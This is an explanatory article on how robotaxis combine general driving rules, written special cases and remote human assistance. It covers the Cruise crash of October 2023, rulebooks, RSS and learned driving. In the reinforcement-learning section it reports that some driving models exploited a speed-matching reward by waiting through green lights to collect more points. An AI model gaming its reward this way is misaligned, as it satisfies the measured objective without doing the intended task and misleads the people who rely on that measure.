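# How robotaxis combine general driving rules with special cases, and when they ask remote humans for help

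## What a robotaxi does by itself and what it asks a human

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives without a person at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla run smaller ones. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide carry passengers in several Chinese cities. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software on the vehicle that together do the driving.

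For most of a trip, the ADS follows general driving rules, such as keeping a safe gap, stopping at red lights and not crossing solid lines. Sometimes a general rule gives the wrong result, as when a police officer waves cars through a junction against the signal. Developers write or train separate behaviour for these special cases, usually after a vehicle has handled one badly on the road. When neither the general rules nor the special-case behaviour covers a situation well, the ADS can send a help request to a remote operator, a person in an operations centre who may be thousands of miles away. Developers disagree about how much to rely on general rules, special cases and people.

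### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe an ADS as a loop of four steps that repeats many times a second.

Most robotaxis sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses; Tesla relies on cameras. Software turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. It then estimates where each nearby road user could be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, it might give a cyclist near a junction a high probability of riding straight on and a lower one of turning across the car's path. The planning software then generates candidate paths for the car, rejects those that would hit something or break a firm rule, and scores the rest for safety, legality, comfort and progress. The control software converts the best path into steering,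 braking and acceleration. The whole process repeats with new sensor data a fraction of a second later, so the car follows each plan only briefly. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one learned model, which still does the same jobs.

Many companies also give the vehicle a detailed map, made in advance by driving the streets with similar sensors. The map shows lane boundaries, kerbs, stop lines, speed limits and the positions of traffic lights. The software matches live sensor readings against it to work out the car's position far more precisely than satellite navigation alone allows. The map also fills in details the sensors briefly miss, such as a lane marking under a parked lorry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, published by an association of vehicle engineers, gives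 the example of an ADS that uses a digital map, among other aids, to get past a short stretch of missing lane lines. But maps go out of date. If a road crew closes a lane overnight, the map may still show it as open the next morning when the cameras detect cones there.

### What Level 4 means

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to what the system does and what it leaves to a human. These levels are defined in terms of the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and watching and responding to the road. The task does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

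At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, but someone must stay ready to take over when it issues an alert. At Level 4, the ADS also handles its own failures, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". Driverless taxis are Level 4. A Level 4 ADS works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. A Level 5 ADS would work on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

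That domain can also shrink. In November 2026, after several Waymo cars entered active construction zones, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's vehicles from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. The vehicle may leave traffic and park at the kerb, but SAE International also allows it to stop in its current path, depending on what has failed and where. "Minimal risk" refers to the risk of a crash, and a car stopped in a traffic lane can still delay a bus or a fire engine.

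The manufacturer assigns Level 4 based on a vehicle's design, so a vehicle that drives badly does not drop to Level 3 as a result. Still, the label implies that the car has to stay safe if nobody in the operations centre answers. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has made this a formal requirement. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, that a truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

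### Advising, driving and watching from a distance

The SAE standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when its ADS cannot manage a situation. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The ADS performs the entire driving task, including driving over the bag.

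Remote driving means that a distant person performs some or all of the driving task in real time. A remote driver watches for hazards and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. The standard avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. Confusion persisted, and in 2023 an industry consortium published SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, partly to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The definitions had not changed by March 2026, when SAE International's website still listed the April 2021 revision of the standard.

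SAE International has no separate term for a person who continuously watches a driverless car and stands ready to stop it. The nearest case in its standard is a car that parks itself while its owner stands outside, holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the way, the owner releases the button and the car stops. SAE classes the owner as a remote driver because looking out for the dog is part of the driving task. That system is only Level 2, so the example does not fully apply to a robotaxi.

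The British national standards body, BSI (2023), defines remote driving to include "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" from beyond line of sight, and it excludes such interventions from remote assistance. Under this definition, a person whose job is to watch and step in can count as driving even if they never touch a control.

Companies therefore describe remote monitoring carefully. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) denies that its remote staff continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles, and rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers for that reason. Zoox, in its reply to Markey, said its remote staff monitor the fleet but don't get involved until the ADS sends a request. That seems closer to overseeing a service than to watching the road for a particular car. The companies also differ in what they let remote staff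 do to a stuck vehicle, and a few of the tools come close to remote driving.

### The size of the fleets and of the remote workforce

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time.

The fleet has since grown by about half. The November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), though a recall count can include cars that are not carrying passengers. A month earlier, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the number at 4,000, with 20,000 planned for the end of 2027. The service had reached 15 American cities by early November, up from six in February (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of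 L.A. County*).

Ridership is less certain. Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March, ten times the May 2024 figure, Oh reports in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. In mid-November a spokesperson still put the number at "over half a million". The forecasting service FutureSearch suspects that the true number is now higher, since weekly driverless miles had reached six million by late November. Miles are an imperfect guide to ridership because cars also drive empty between passengers.

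Other American fleets are much smaller. Uber, which offers other companies' robotaxis through its app, expects to have 700 online worldwide by the end of 2026 and 2,000 a year later, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*.

There is far less information about the remote agents. Only Waymo, of the seven companies that answered Markey, gave a headcount, and February's figure of 70 appears to be its latest. Waymo wrote to Markey that about half of its agents were in the United States, at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include an American team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

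Waymo keeps its staffing ratio confidential. Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 people gives 43 vehicles each, but that is too high because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. Hours of work are a better guide. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 11,800 hours a week, which in February came to one hour for every 340 miles or 34 rides. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, even if the agents did nothing else. They therefore could not have given each passenger's car undivided attention, though one person could have been glancing across many screens. Today's headcount can't be inferred from the larger fleet, because Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially but withheld the rate.

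### An odd row of cones

Suppose a robotaxi is driving in the right of two lanes going its way. Ahead, a row of cones drifts from the kerb across the right lane and stops near the dividing line. Two cones have fallen over, and one stands in the left lane. Waymo's *Fleet response* uses a similar example, a construction site with an atypical arrangement of cones, to explain when the company's vehicles might ask for help.

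The sensors detect every cone, and the map shows two open lanes. The ADS must decide which rule applies. The general rule is to keep to the lane, and the rule for roadworks is to leave a closed lane and merge, so the choice depends on which lane the cones close. The car must move left if they close the right lane, but if the stray cone marks a closure on the left, that move would take the car into the works.

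A robotaxi can have the right rule and still fail to apply it if the software loses track of the conditions that trigger it. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, The Straits Times reported. The fix addressed how the car responds to manual traffic control.

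At the cones, neither interpretation is clearly better. The ADS slows, stops if necessary, and must decide whether to ask a human for help, which requires some measure of its own uncertainty. Companies set this threshold differently from the SAE definition, which covers situations the ADS cannot manage. Waymo's letter to Markey, for example, described requests in ambiguous situations even where the ADS could confidently proceed.

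A low threshold for requesting help takes up staff time, but failing to ask can be worse. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argued that frequent calls for help are an economic problem, while the safety problem is a car that should ask for help but keeps driving in error. Waymo's other November recall involved a fault at least close to what he had in mind, in which a vehicle enters a closed freeway lane and keeps going.

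In this case the car asks a remote agent which lane the cones close. Waymo gives a median latency, the time the signal takes to travel one way, of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The agent's part takes longer. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see, for example, a passing van knock the cones over. The agent then answers that the right lane is closed. In harder scenes the agent can name a lane for the car to use or propose a path.

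The exchange takes seconds on average, and the ADS stays in control of the car throughout. Waymo told Markey that its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, but the company published no numbers that outsiders could use to check this.

When an answer arrives, the ADS must decide whether to accept it. It checks the advice against current sensor data, because the street may have changed. The car merges left and drives past the works if the lane is clear, but waits if a cyclist is coming up on that side. Waymo's letter describes a recorded case in which a car delayed taking a suggested route for this reason. If the ADS finds no safe way to follow the advice, the car stays where it is. It may set off by itself once the scene clears, or a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

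The sensors can detect a cyclist, but a remote human's mistaken answer about the cones is harder to catch, because a closed lane with nobody working in it can look as drivable as an open one.

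## The case for written rules with ranked exceptions

A car facing the stray cones has to break one rule to follow another. Some engineers think the developer should decide beforehand, in writing, which rule the car should break. A regulator can then read the decision, and a test engineer can check that the car follows it. The rival approach trains the car on recorded driving and leaves the priorities implicit in what it has learned. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that a system built that way is too opaque: "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason". All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

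### State machines in the 2007 Urban Challenge

On 3 November 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research body, held a race for driverless cars in a mock town in Victorville, California. The eleven finalists had to take turns at stop signs, merge into moving traffic, park, and turn round when a road was blocked. Stanford University's entry, a converted Volkswagen called Junior, came second. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008) describe in *Junior* how the car's software switched between 13 driving modes. In this arrangement, which engineers call a finite state machine, the software is always in exactly one mode, and written conditions determine when it moves to another.

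Junior had modes for driving forward, waiting at a stop sign, crossing a junction and waiting while another car went out of turn at a four-way stop. If it waited too long behind an obstruction, or kept passing over the same spot, the software switched to an exception mode. In a blocked lane, Junior would stop, wait for oncoming traffic and cross the yellow line. If the opposite lane was blocked too, it would make a U-turn and correct its map. When the car had made no progress for a long time, a general-purpose path planner took over and headed for a nearby point without obeying traffic rules. The order of the timeouts implicitly ranked the rules, since Junior could break more of them the longer it was stuck.

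The race barely tested these exceptions. Junior waited behind a disabled robot and then passed it on the left, but the organisers repeatedly paused Junior when it met traffic jams, and it almost never entered an exception mode.

Junior made its two poor decisions in ordinary driving. Before the race, the team had reduced the gap it required for merging, because the car had been too cautious in the qualifying event. In the race, it turned left so closely in front of a robot doing 20 mph that the people in the chase car paused the other robot. The new threshold was too low for merges at higher speeds. Later, in a wide lane, Junior began pulling alongside a car that was waiting at a stop sign. A rule for passing parked cars is not much use until the software can tell them from waiting ones, which Montemerlo and colleagues note is hard for a robot.

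Other teams had similar trouble. In *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving*, Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues described the state machine that the California Institute of Technology's car used to recognise the current situation and impose the matching traffic rules. They acknowledged shortcomings after the qualifying rounds. Midway through the race, the cars from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Cornell University collided at low speed. Miller, Campbell and colleagues used both cars' logs to trace the causes, which included planning software that put too much weight on lane constraints and too little on how close the other car was. Such mistakes about priorities are hard to spot in a state machine because no single place in the code lists the priorities.

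### A following distance that engineers can prove safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that a developer could prove a car obeys, whatever software drives it. They started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), offers a guarantee that the car will never cause a crash. No rules can guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape another car that swerves into it.

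RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit someone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something other drivers give it, and be careful where it cannot see far. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, perhaps more gently than the car ahead. The gap is safe if the cars have not touched by the time both have stopped:

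$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake,min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake,max}}}\right\}$$

- $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap, from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front one.
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
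- $a_{\text{brake,min}}$ is the gentlest braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- $a_{\text{brake,max}}$ is the hardest braking the front car is assumed capable of.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s, or 30 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response time the rear car covers 6.7 + 0.375 = 7.08 metres and reaches 14.9 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 14.9² ÷ 8 = 27.75 metres. The front car needs 13.4² ÷ 16 = 11.22 metres to stop. The safe gap is 7.08 + 27.75 − 11.22 = 23.6 metres, or about five car lengths.

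The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 9.7 metres. If it took a full second to respond, the gap would grow to 37.3 metres. The rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake, so somebody has to choose a value. If the value is very high, the robotaxi stays 34.8 metres back at this speed, as if every car ahead were standing still. If it is low, a car ahead that brakes unusually hard can cause a collision that the proof had ruled out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these numbers. For a regulator, this is probably the method's best feature, because people who disagree about how cautious a robotaxi should be can debate a specific number.

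RSS pairs the formula with a required reaction, called the proper response. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may accelerate by no more than the assumed amount during the response time. In this example, it must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it may not start moving. The proof takes dangerous episodes one at a time. Each starts from a safe gap, and the formula leaves enough room for the proper response, so the episode ends without contact and the next one also starts from a safe gap. The car can calculate the limit for each neighbouring vehicle separately and then obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

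Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer a proof to test mileage because testing would take too much driving. They put the human fatality rate at about one per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, a developer would have to drive 30 million miles to show that its cars match this rate, and 30 billion miles to show that they are a thousand times safer. Changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting again. But the proof covers only the planning and assumes the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the sensors measure a 15-metre gap as 30 metres, the car can follow the rule exactly and still crash.

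A proof on paper is also different from a proof about code. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) narrows that gap for the rule on following another car. It uses a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to show that cars obeying the rule do not collide, then converts the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Engineers can run that code in simulation and use any counterexample to revise the model. The proof covers only motion along the road, so it does not address cars cutting in.

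*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also criticizes RSS for expressing its rules as equations of motion and never stating them in a formal logic, which leaves readers unable to work out what the rules jointly imply. It proposes adding a logic of obligation and permission, which would help a regulator check whether two rules can ever conflict. The addition would not help with the cones or a police officer's hand signals, because neither RSS nor this logic is meant to cover traffic law in general.

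### Ranking the rules

Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who had worked on the Caltech state machine, later helped develop a method for writing out the priorities explicitly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method, which they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

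In a rulebook, a rule is a function that scores a possible outcome, meaning the paths of the car and everyone around it. The score is zero if the outcome complies fully and larger the worse the violation. For a 45 km/h limit, the score could be the time the car spends above 45 km/h. For a rule about hurting people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The car will sometimes have to violate a rule, so rules score outcomes without forbidding any, and the car always has a least bad choice.

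The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols, for every rule $r$ with $r(y) < r(x)$, there is a higher-ranked rule $r'$ with $r'(x) < r'(y)$. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

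Censi and colleagues apply this to a case where an obstacle blocks the car's lane. They score the car's four possible paths against the rules as follows, with 1 for a violation.

| Path | Blocked | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer |
| c: cross the line, short detour | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer still |
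| d: cross the line, long detour | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

Getting past the blockage ranks highest, so path a loses to all the others. Path length ranks lowest, so c always beats d. The choice between b and c depends on the order of the two middle rules, clearance and lane keeping. If clearance ranks higher, the car crosses the line. Otherwise, it squeezes past. The planner for nuTonomy's test car, a Renault Zoe, produced both paths when the engineers swapped the two rules.

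The line could be solid. In a related example, Censi and colleagues rank a rule against collisions above the rule against crossing a double solid line, so the car crosses the line rather than hit an obstacle it cannot stop for. Adding the same top rule to the blocked-lane example also makes the manoeuvre safe for other people. If an oncoming car is near, paths c and d score badly on the most important rule. If the lane is too narrow, path b does too, and the car stays behind the obstacle even though staying scores badly on the blockage rule. Once the oncoming car has passed, path c ranks best. The engineers do not have to write a separate permission to cross solid lines, but the car's safety still depends on how accurately it predicts where the oncoming car will be.

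Writing the ranking down also exposes choices that many people would dislike, which gives the public something specific to object to. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The second ranking applies the RSS idea of responsibility, and it allows a faster crash to avoid one that would be the car's fault. Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not make that decision, and that national or global regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

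A less obvious weakness of a strict ranking is that it allows no trade-offs. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the car will go any distance over the line to gain a few centimetres of clearance, until the clearance rule is satisfied. Engineers can avoid this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores. Censi and colleagues do so for a lane change near a junction, where the car has to balance changing lanes late against turning sharply. The car's behaviour then depends on the weights, and a regulator would have trouble telling from the rulebook how they affect its driving.

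### How engineers write in a special case

Suppose a developer wants its cars to pass delivery vans that have double-parked beside a solid line. The engineers first need a trigger, which is a condition the software can check against what the car has detected. They might require that the van has not moved for ten seconds, that no red light or queue explains the stop, and that the car can see far enough along the opposite lane. Then they specify what the car should do, such as cross the line at low speed and return to its lane within a certain distance. They also have to specify when the exception ends and what the car does if the van pulls away while the car is beside it.

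The developer then has to rank the exception. Permission to pass must rank above lane keeping, or it would never take effect, but below avoiding a collision and yielding to oncoming traffic. The developer can also require a remote operator to approve the manoeuvre first.

The tests must include both scenes where the exception should apply and similar scenes where it should not. For example, it should not apply when the vehicle ahead is waiting for a pedestrian or is a school bus loading children, a case that led to a Waymo recall. Junior's mistake at the stop sign is another such case.

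An exception that passes all these tests can still fail in combination with another. Suppose a second exception requires the car to pull towards the kerb and stop when an ambulance approaches from behind. If the ambulance arrives while the car is halfway past the van, there is no kerb to pull towards, and stopping would block both lanes. The car should finish the pass first. Neither exception includes that instruction, so the engineers need another rule for the overlap, with its own trigger and tests.

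Censi and colleagues treat this problem mathematically. They call adding a rule "a potentially destructive operation" and show that it is certain to preserve the existing preferences only if the new rule ranks below every other. It is also safe, in this sense, to rank a pair of rules that the rulebook had left unranked, or to merge rules of equal rank in a suitable way. But an exception has to override another rule, so it cannot rank last. Suppose the engineers add a rule against entering the opposite lane near a school and rank it above clearance. Near a school, the car will now prefer squeezing past the van to crossing the line. The engineers may have intended that, but the theorem no longer guarantees that their other decisions are unchanged.

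The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, which make 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take a rulebook of about 200. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Most of these combinations will never matter, but someone has to work out which ones do. Sorting the 200 rules into about a dozen priority groups, as Censi and colleagues propose, makes the ranking easier to write and read, but it doesn't reduce the number of traffic situations in which several rules apply at once.

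### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a rule that its cars should pull over out of traffic after certain collisions. On most streets, that is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition. But on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, one of its cars followed the rule while a pedestrian was underneath it.

The woman had been crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses published data to reconstruct what happened next. About a twentieth of a second after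 stopping, the car set off again to pull over, dragging the woman some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a problem with the vehicle's motion. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise (2024) released the most detailed account of the cause, a report it commissioned from a law firm, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. According to Exponent, Cruise's software had several possible responses to a collision, including making an emergency stop and moving to the outermost lane to stop there. The software wrongly concluded that the impact had been on the side of the car, so it started the move to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

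The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could not pull over any further. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The software had also lost track of where the woman was, because the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. Recognising her more reliably as a pedestrian would not have changed what the car did, since the software responded the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle.

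The software already contained the written exception that the situation called for, but it misclassified the impact, so the exception did not take effect. This is a serious problem for the idea that explicit rules make driving checkable. An inspector could have read both rules, found them sensible and approved them. A proof that the car always moves to the outermost lane after a side impact would have been valid, but it would not have helped the woman.

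Koopman thinks the rule itself was also flawed. Within a few seconds, the software had tracked a pedestrian into the next lane, recorded the Nissan hitting her and then lost her. He argues that a car in that situation should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. Koopman advises readers to assume that Cruise's reports present the company as favorably as possible, so a concession like this deserves more weight than the passages that defend the car.

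His version of the rule seems better because a car that stays put unnecessarily only blocks a lane, while one that moves without knowing what is underneath it can kill someone. He suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have led the designers to favour moving. But "stay where you are" would still need exceptions for a car that has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire.

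An earlier part of the same event supports the advocates of written rules. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's own lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for her safety. A firm rule against accelerating towards someone in the car's path would have kept the car from speeding up, whatever the model predicted, and the car would have been moving more slowly a few seconds later, when she was thrown back into the lane. But the statute's phrase "as necessary" is ambiguous, and whoever turns it into code has to decide what it requires.

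California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In its order, the department said that the pullover had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", and accused Cruise of failing to disclose it.

### Repairing the rule

The standard reply to a failure like this one is that developers can refine a written rule. Cruise did so within about five weeks. On 7 November it filed a recall with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to correct the safety defect by updating the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of its investigation, describes a fault in the collision-detection software that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise told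 the agency that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

Written rules are supposed to make this kind of fix possible. The engineers could identify the faulty condition, change it and check the new version against the recorded event. With a learned planner, they would have had to retrain the model and then look for side effects in behaviour that nobody had written down.

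The evidence that the repair worked is thin. The claim about the updated car is Cruise's own, and the company admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA about this same crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise also never proved the revised rule in a large driverless service, because it had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025. Real collisions would have provided few tests anyway, since only five of the 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians that Cruise identified for the agency involved a collision. Because these collisions are so rare, engineers have to use simulation and imagination to find gaps in a rule for what to do after hitting a person.

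Some Cruise employees described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to the law firm's report as Koopman cites it. Koopman argues that a developer's sense of what is plausible should not override methodical safety engineering.

Engineers can close some of these gaps without foreseeing the exact event if they write the trigger around what the car can no longer detect. "Do not move after an impact while a recently tracked person is unaccounted for" covers both the Cruise collision and a child who falls behind a parked van. In the case behind Waymo's recall, where a traffic officer was hidden from view, a similar rule could keep the officer's last instruction in force, or keep the car stopped, until the software has good evidence that the officer has gone. Engineers would still have to decide how long the software should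 keep track of someone the car can no longer detect.

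## The case for driving learned from data

Advocates of learned driving think engineers will never finish writing rules for every situation. A car may encounter a sofa on the motorway or an officer who waves one lane on and holds another, and each new rule has to fit with all the existing ones. These advocates propose training a model on a very large amount of real and simulated driving, so that it learns ordinary behaviour and the exceptions together.

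*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that does very well in the CARLA driving simulator, to illustrate the problem. The simulator tells PDM-Lite which type of hazard is coming, and the planner has special rules for some types. The paper's test contains only seven types of hazard. On a real street, a planner isn't told in advance which type is coming, and nobody knows how many types there are.

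Learned models also tend to improve as developers add data, whereas a rulebook changes only when an engineer edits it. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke described Waymo research that treats the paths of road users like sentences built from a vocabulary of small movements, and reported that performance rises with model size and data.

### Learning by copying people

The simplest method, imitation learning, needs only recordings of competent driving. For each recorded moment, the model receives the situation, such as the lanes, the traffic lights and the positions of other road users, and predicts what the driver did next. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the driver's actual choice a higher probability:

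$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

- $s$ is the situation and $a$ is what the driver did in it.
- $D$ is the set of recordings.
- $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to that action.

If the recordings include enough drivers crossing a solid line to pass a delivery van, the model can learn when to cross and when to wait without anyone writing a trigger. But the training formula has no term for collisions, so a steering error that hits a cyclist counts no more than an equally large error on an empty road. The recordings also contain few examples of rare situations.

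Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, tried this method at Waymo and found that 30 million examples were not enough for complex situations. One well-known reason is that small errors compound. The training data contains only situations that a good driver got into, but on the road the model's own driving can lead to different ones. If it steers slightly too far right, it ends up closer to the kerb than almost any recorded driver. It has few examples of how to drive from there, so it will probably do worse at the next step.

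As a rough calculation, suppose a model makes 150 decisions in 15 seconds, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it will make 0.15 bad decisions on average. If it cannot recover from its first mistake, and every later decision is also bad, the average is about 11. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples this average.

Bansal and colleagues responded by artificially disturbing the recorded driving, so that the training data included collisions and cars leaving the road, and by penalising the model for those outcomes. Their model later drove a real car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a method called DAgger, which goes further by training the learner on situations that its own mistakes lead to. The learner drives in simulation using only images, and a stronger teacher model, which has exact information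 about the scene, supplies the action the learner should have taken in each situation it reaches.

### Learning from consequences in simulation

Reinforcement learning does not need a correct answer for each moment. The model drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total more likely. Because the model is driving, it has to deal with the results of its own errors.

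Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, most of them at Waymo, combined the two methods in one objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

- $R$ is the reward at each moment $t$.
- $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model imitates the recordings.

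The reward simply deducted points when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. Plentiful recordings could teach the model to drive naturally in ordinary traffic, and the reward guided its training in rare situations. Lu and colleagues trained it on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They tested it on the 1% of ten-second segments that another model had rated most likely to end in a collision or near miss. It hit something or left the road over 38% less often than a model trained by imitation alone. However, the other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

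Reinforcement learning still depends on human judgement, because someone has to write the reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that some models trained with one popular reward learned to wait at green lights. The car was rewarded for matching an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time. A model could therefore collect more reward by waiting through a brief green until the next red. Their replacement rewards the car only for the share of the route it completes, so the car cannot collect rewards forever. It also reduces the reward while the car is speeding and ends the drive at a collision.

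*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model trained without recordings of human driving. The model learned through self-play, in which copies of it control every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each copy has its own destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. The copies drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The model then beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including one based on recorded city traffic.

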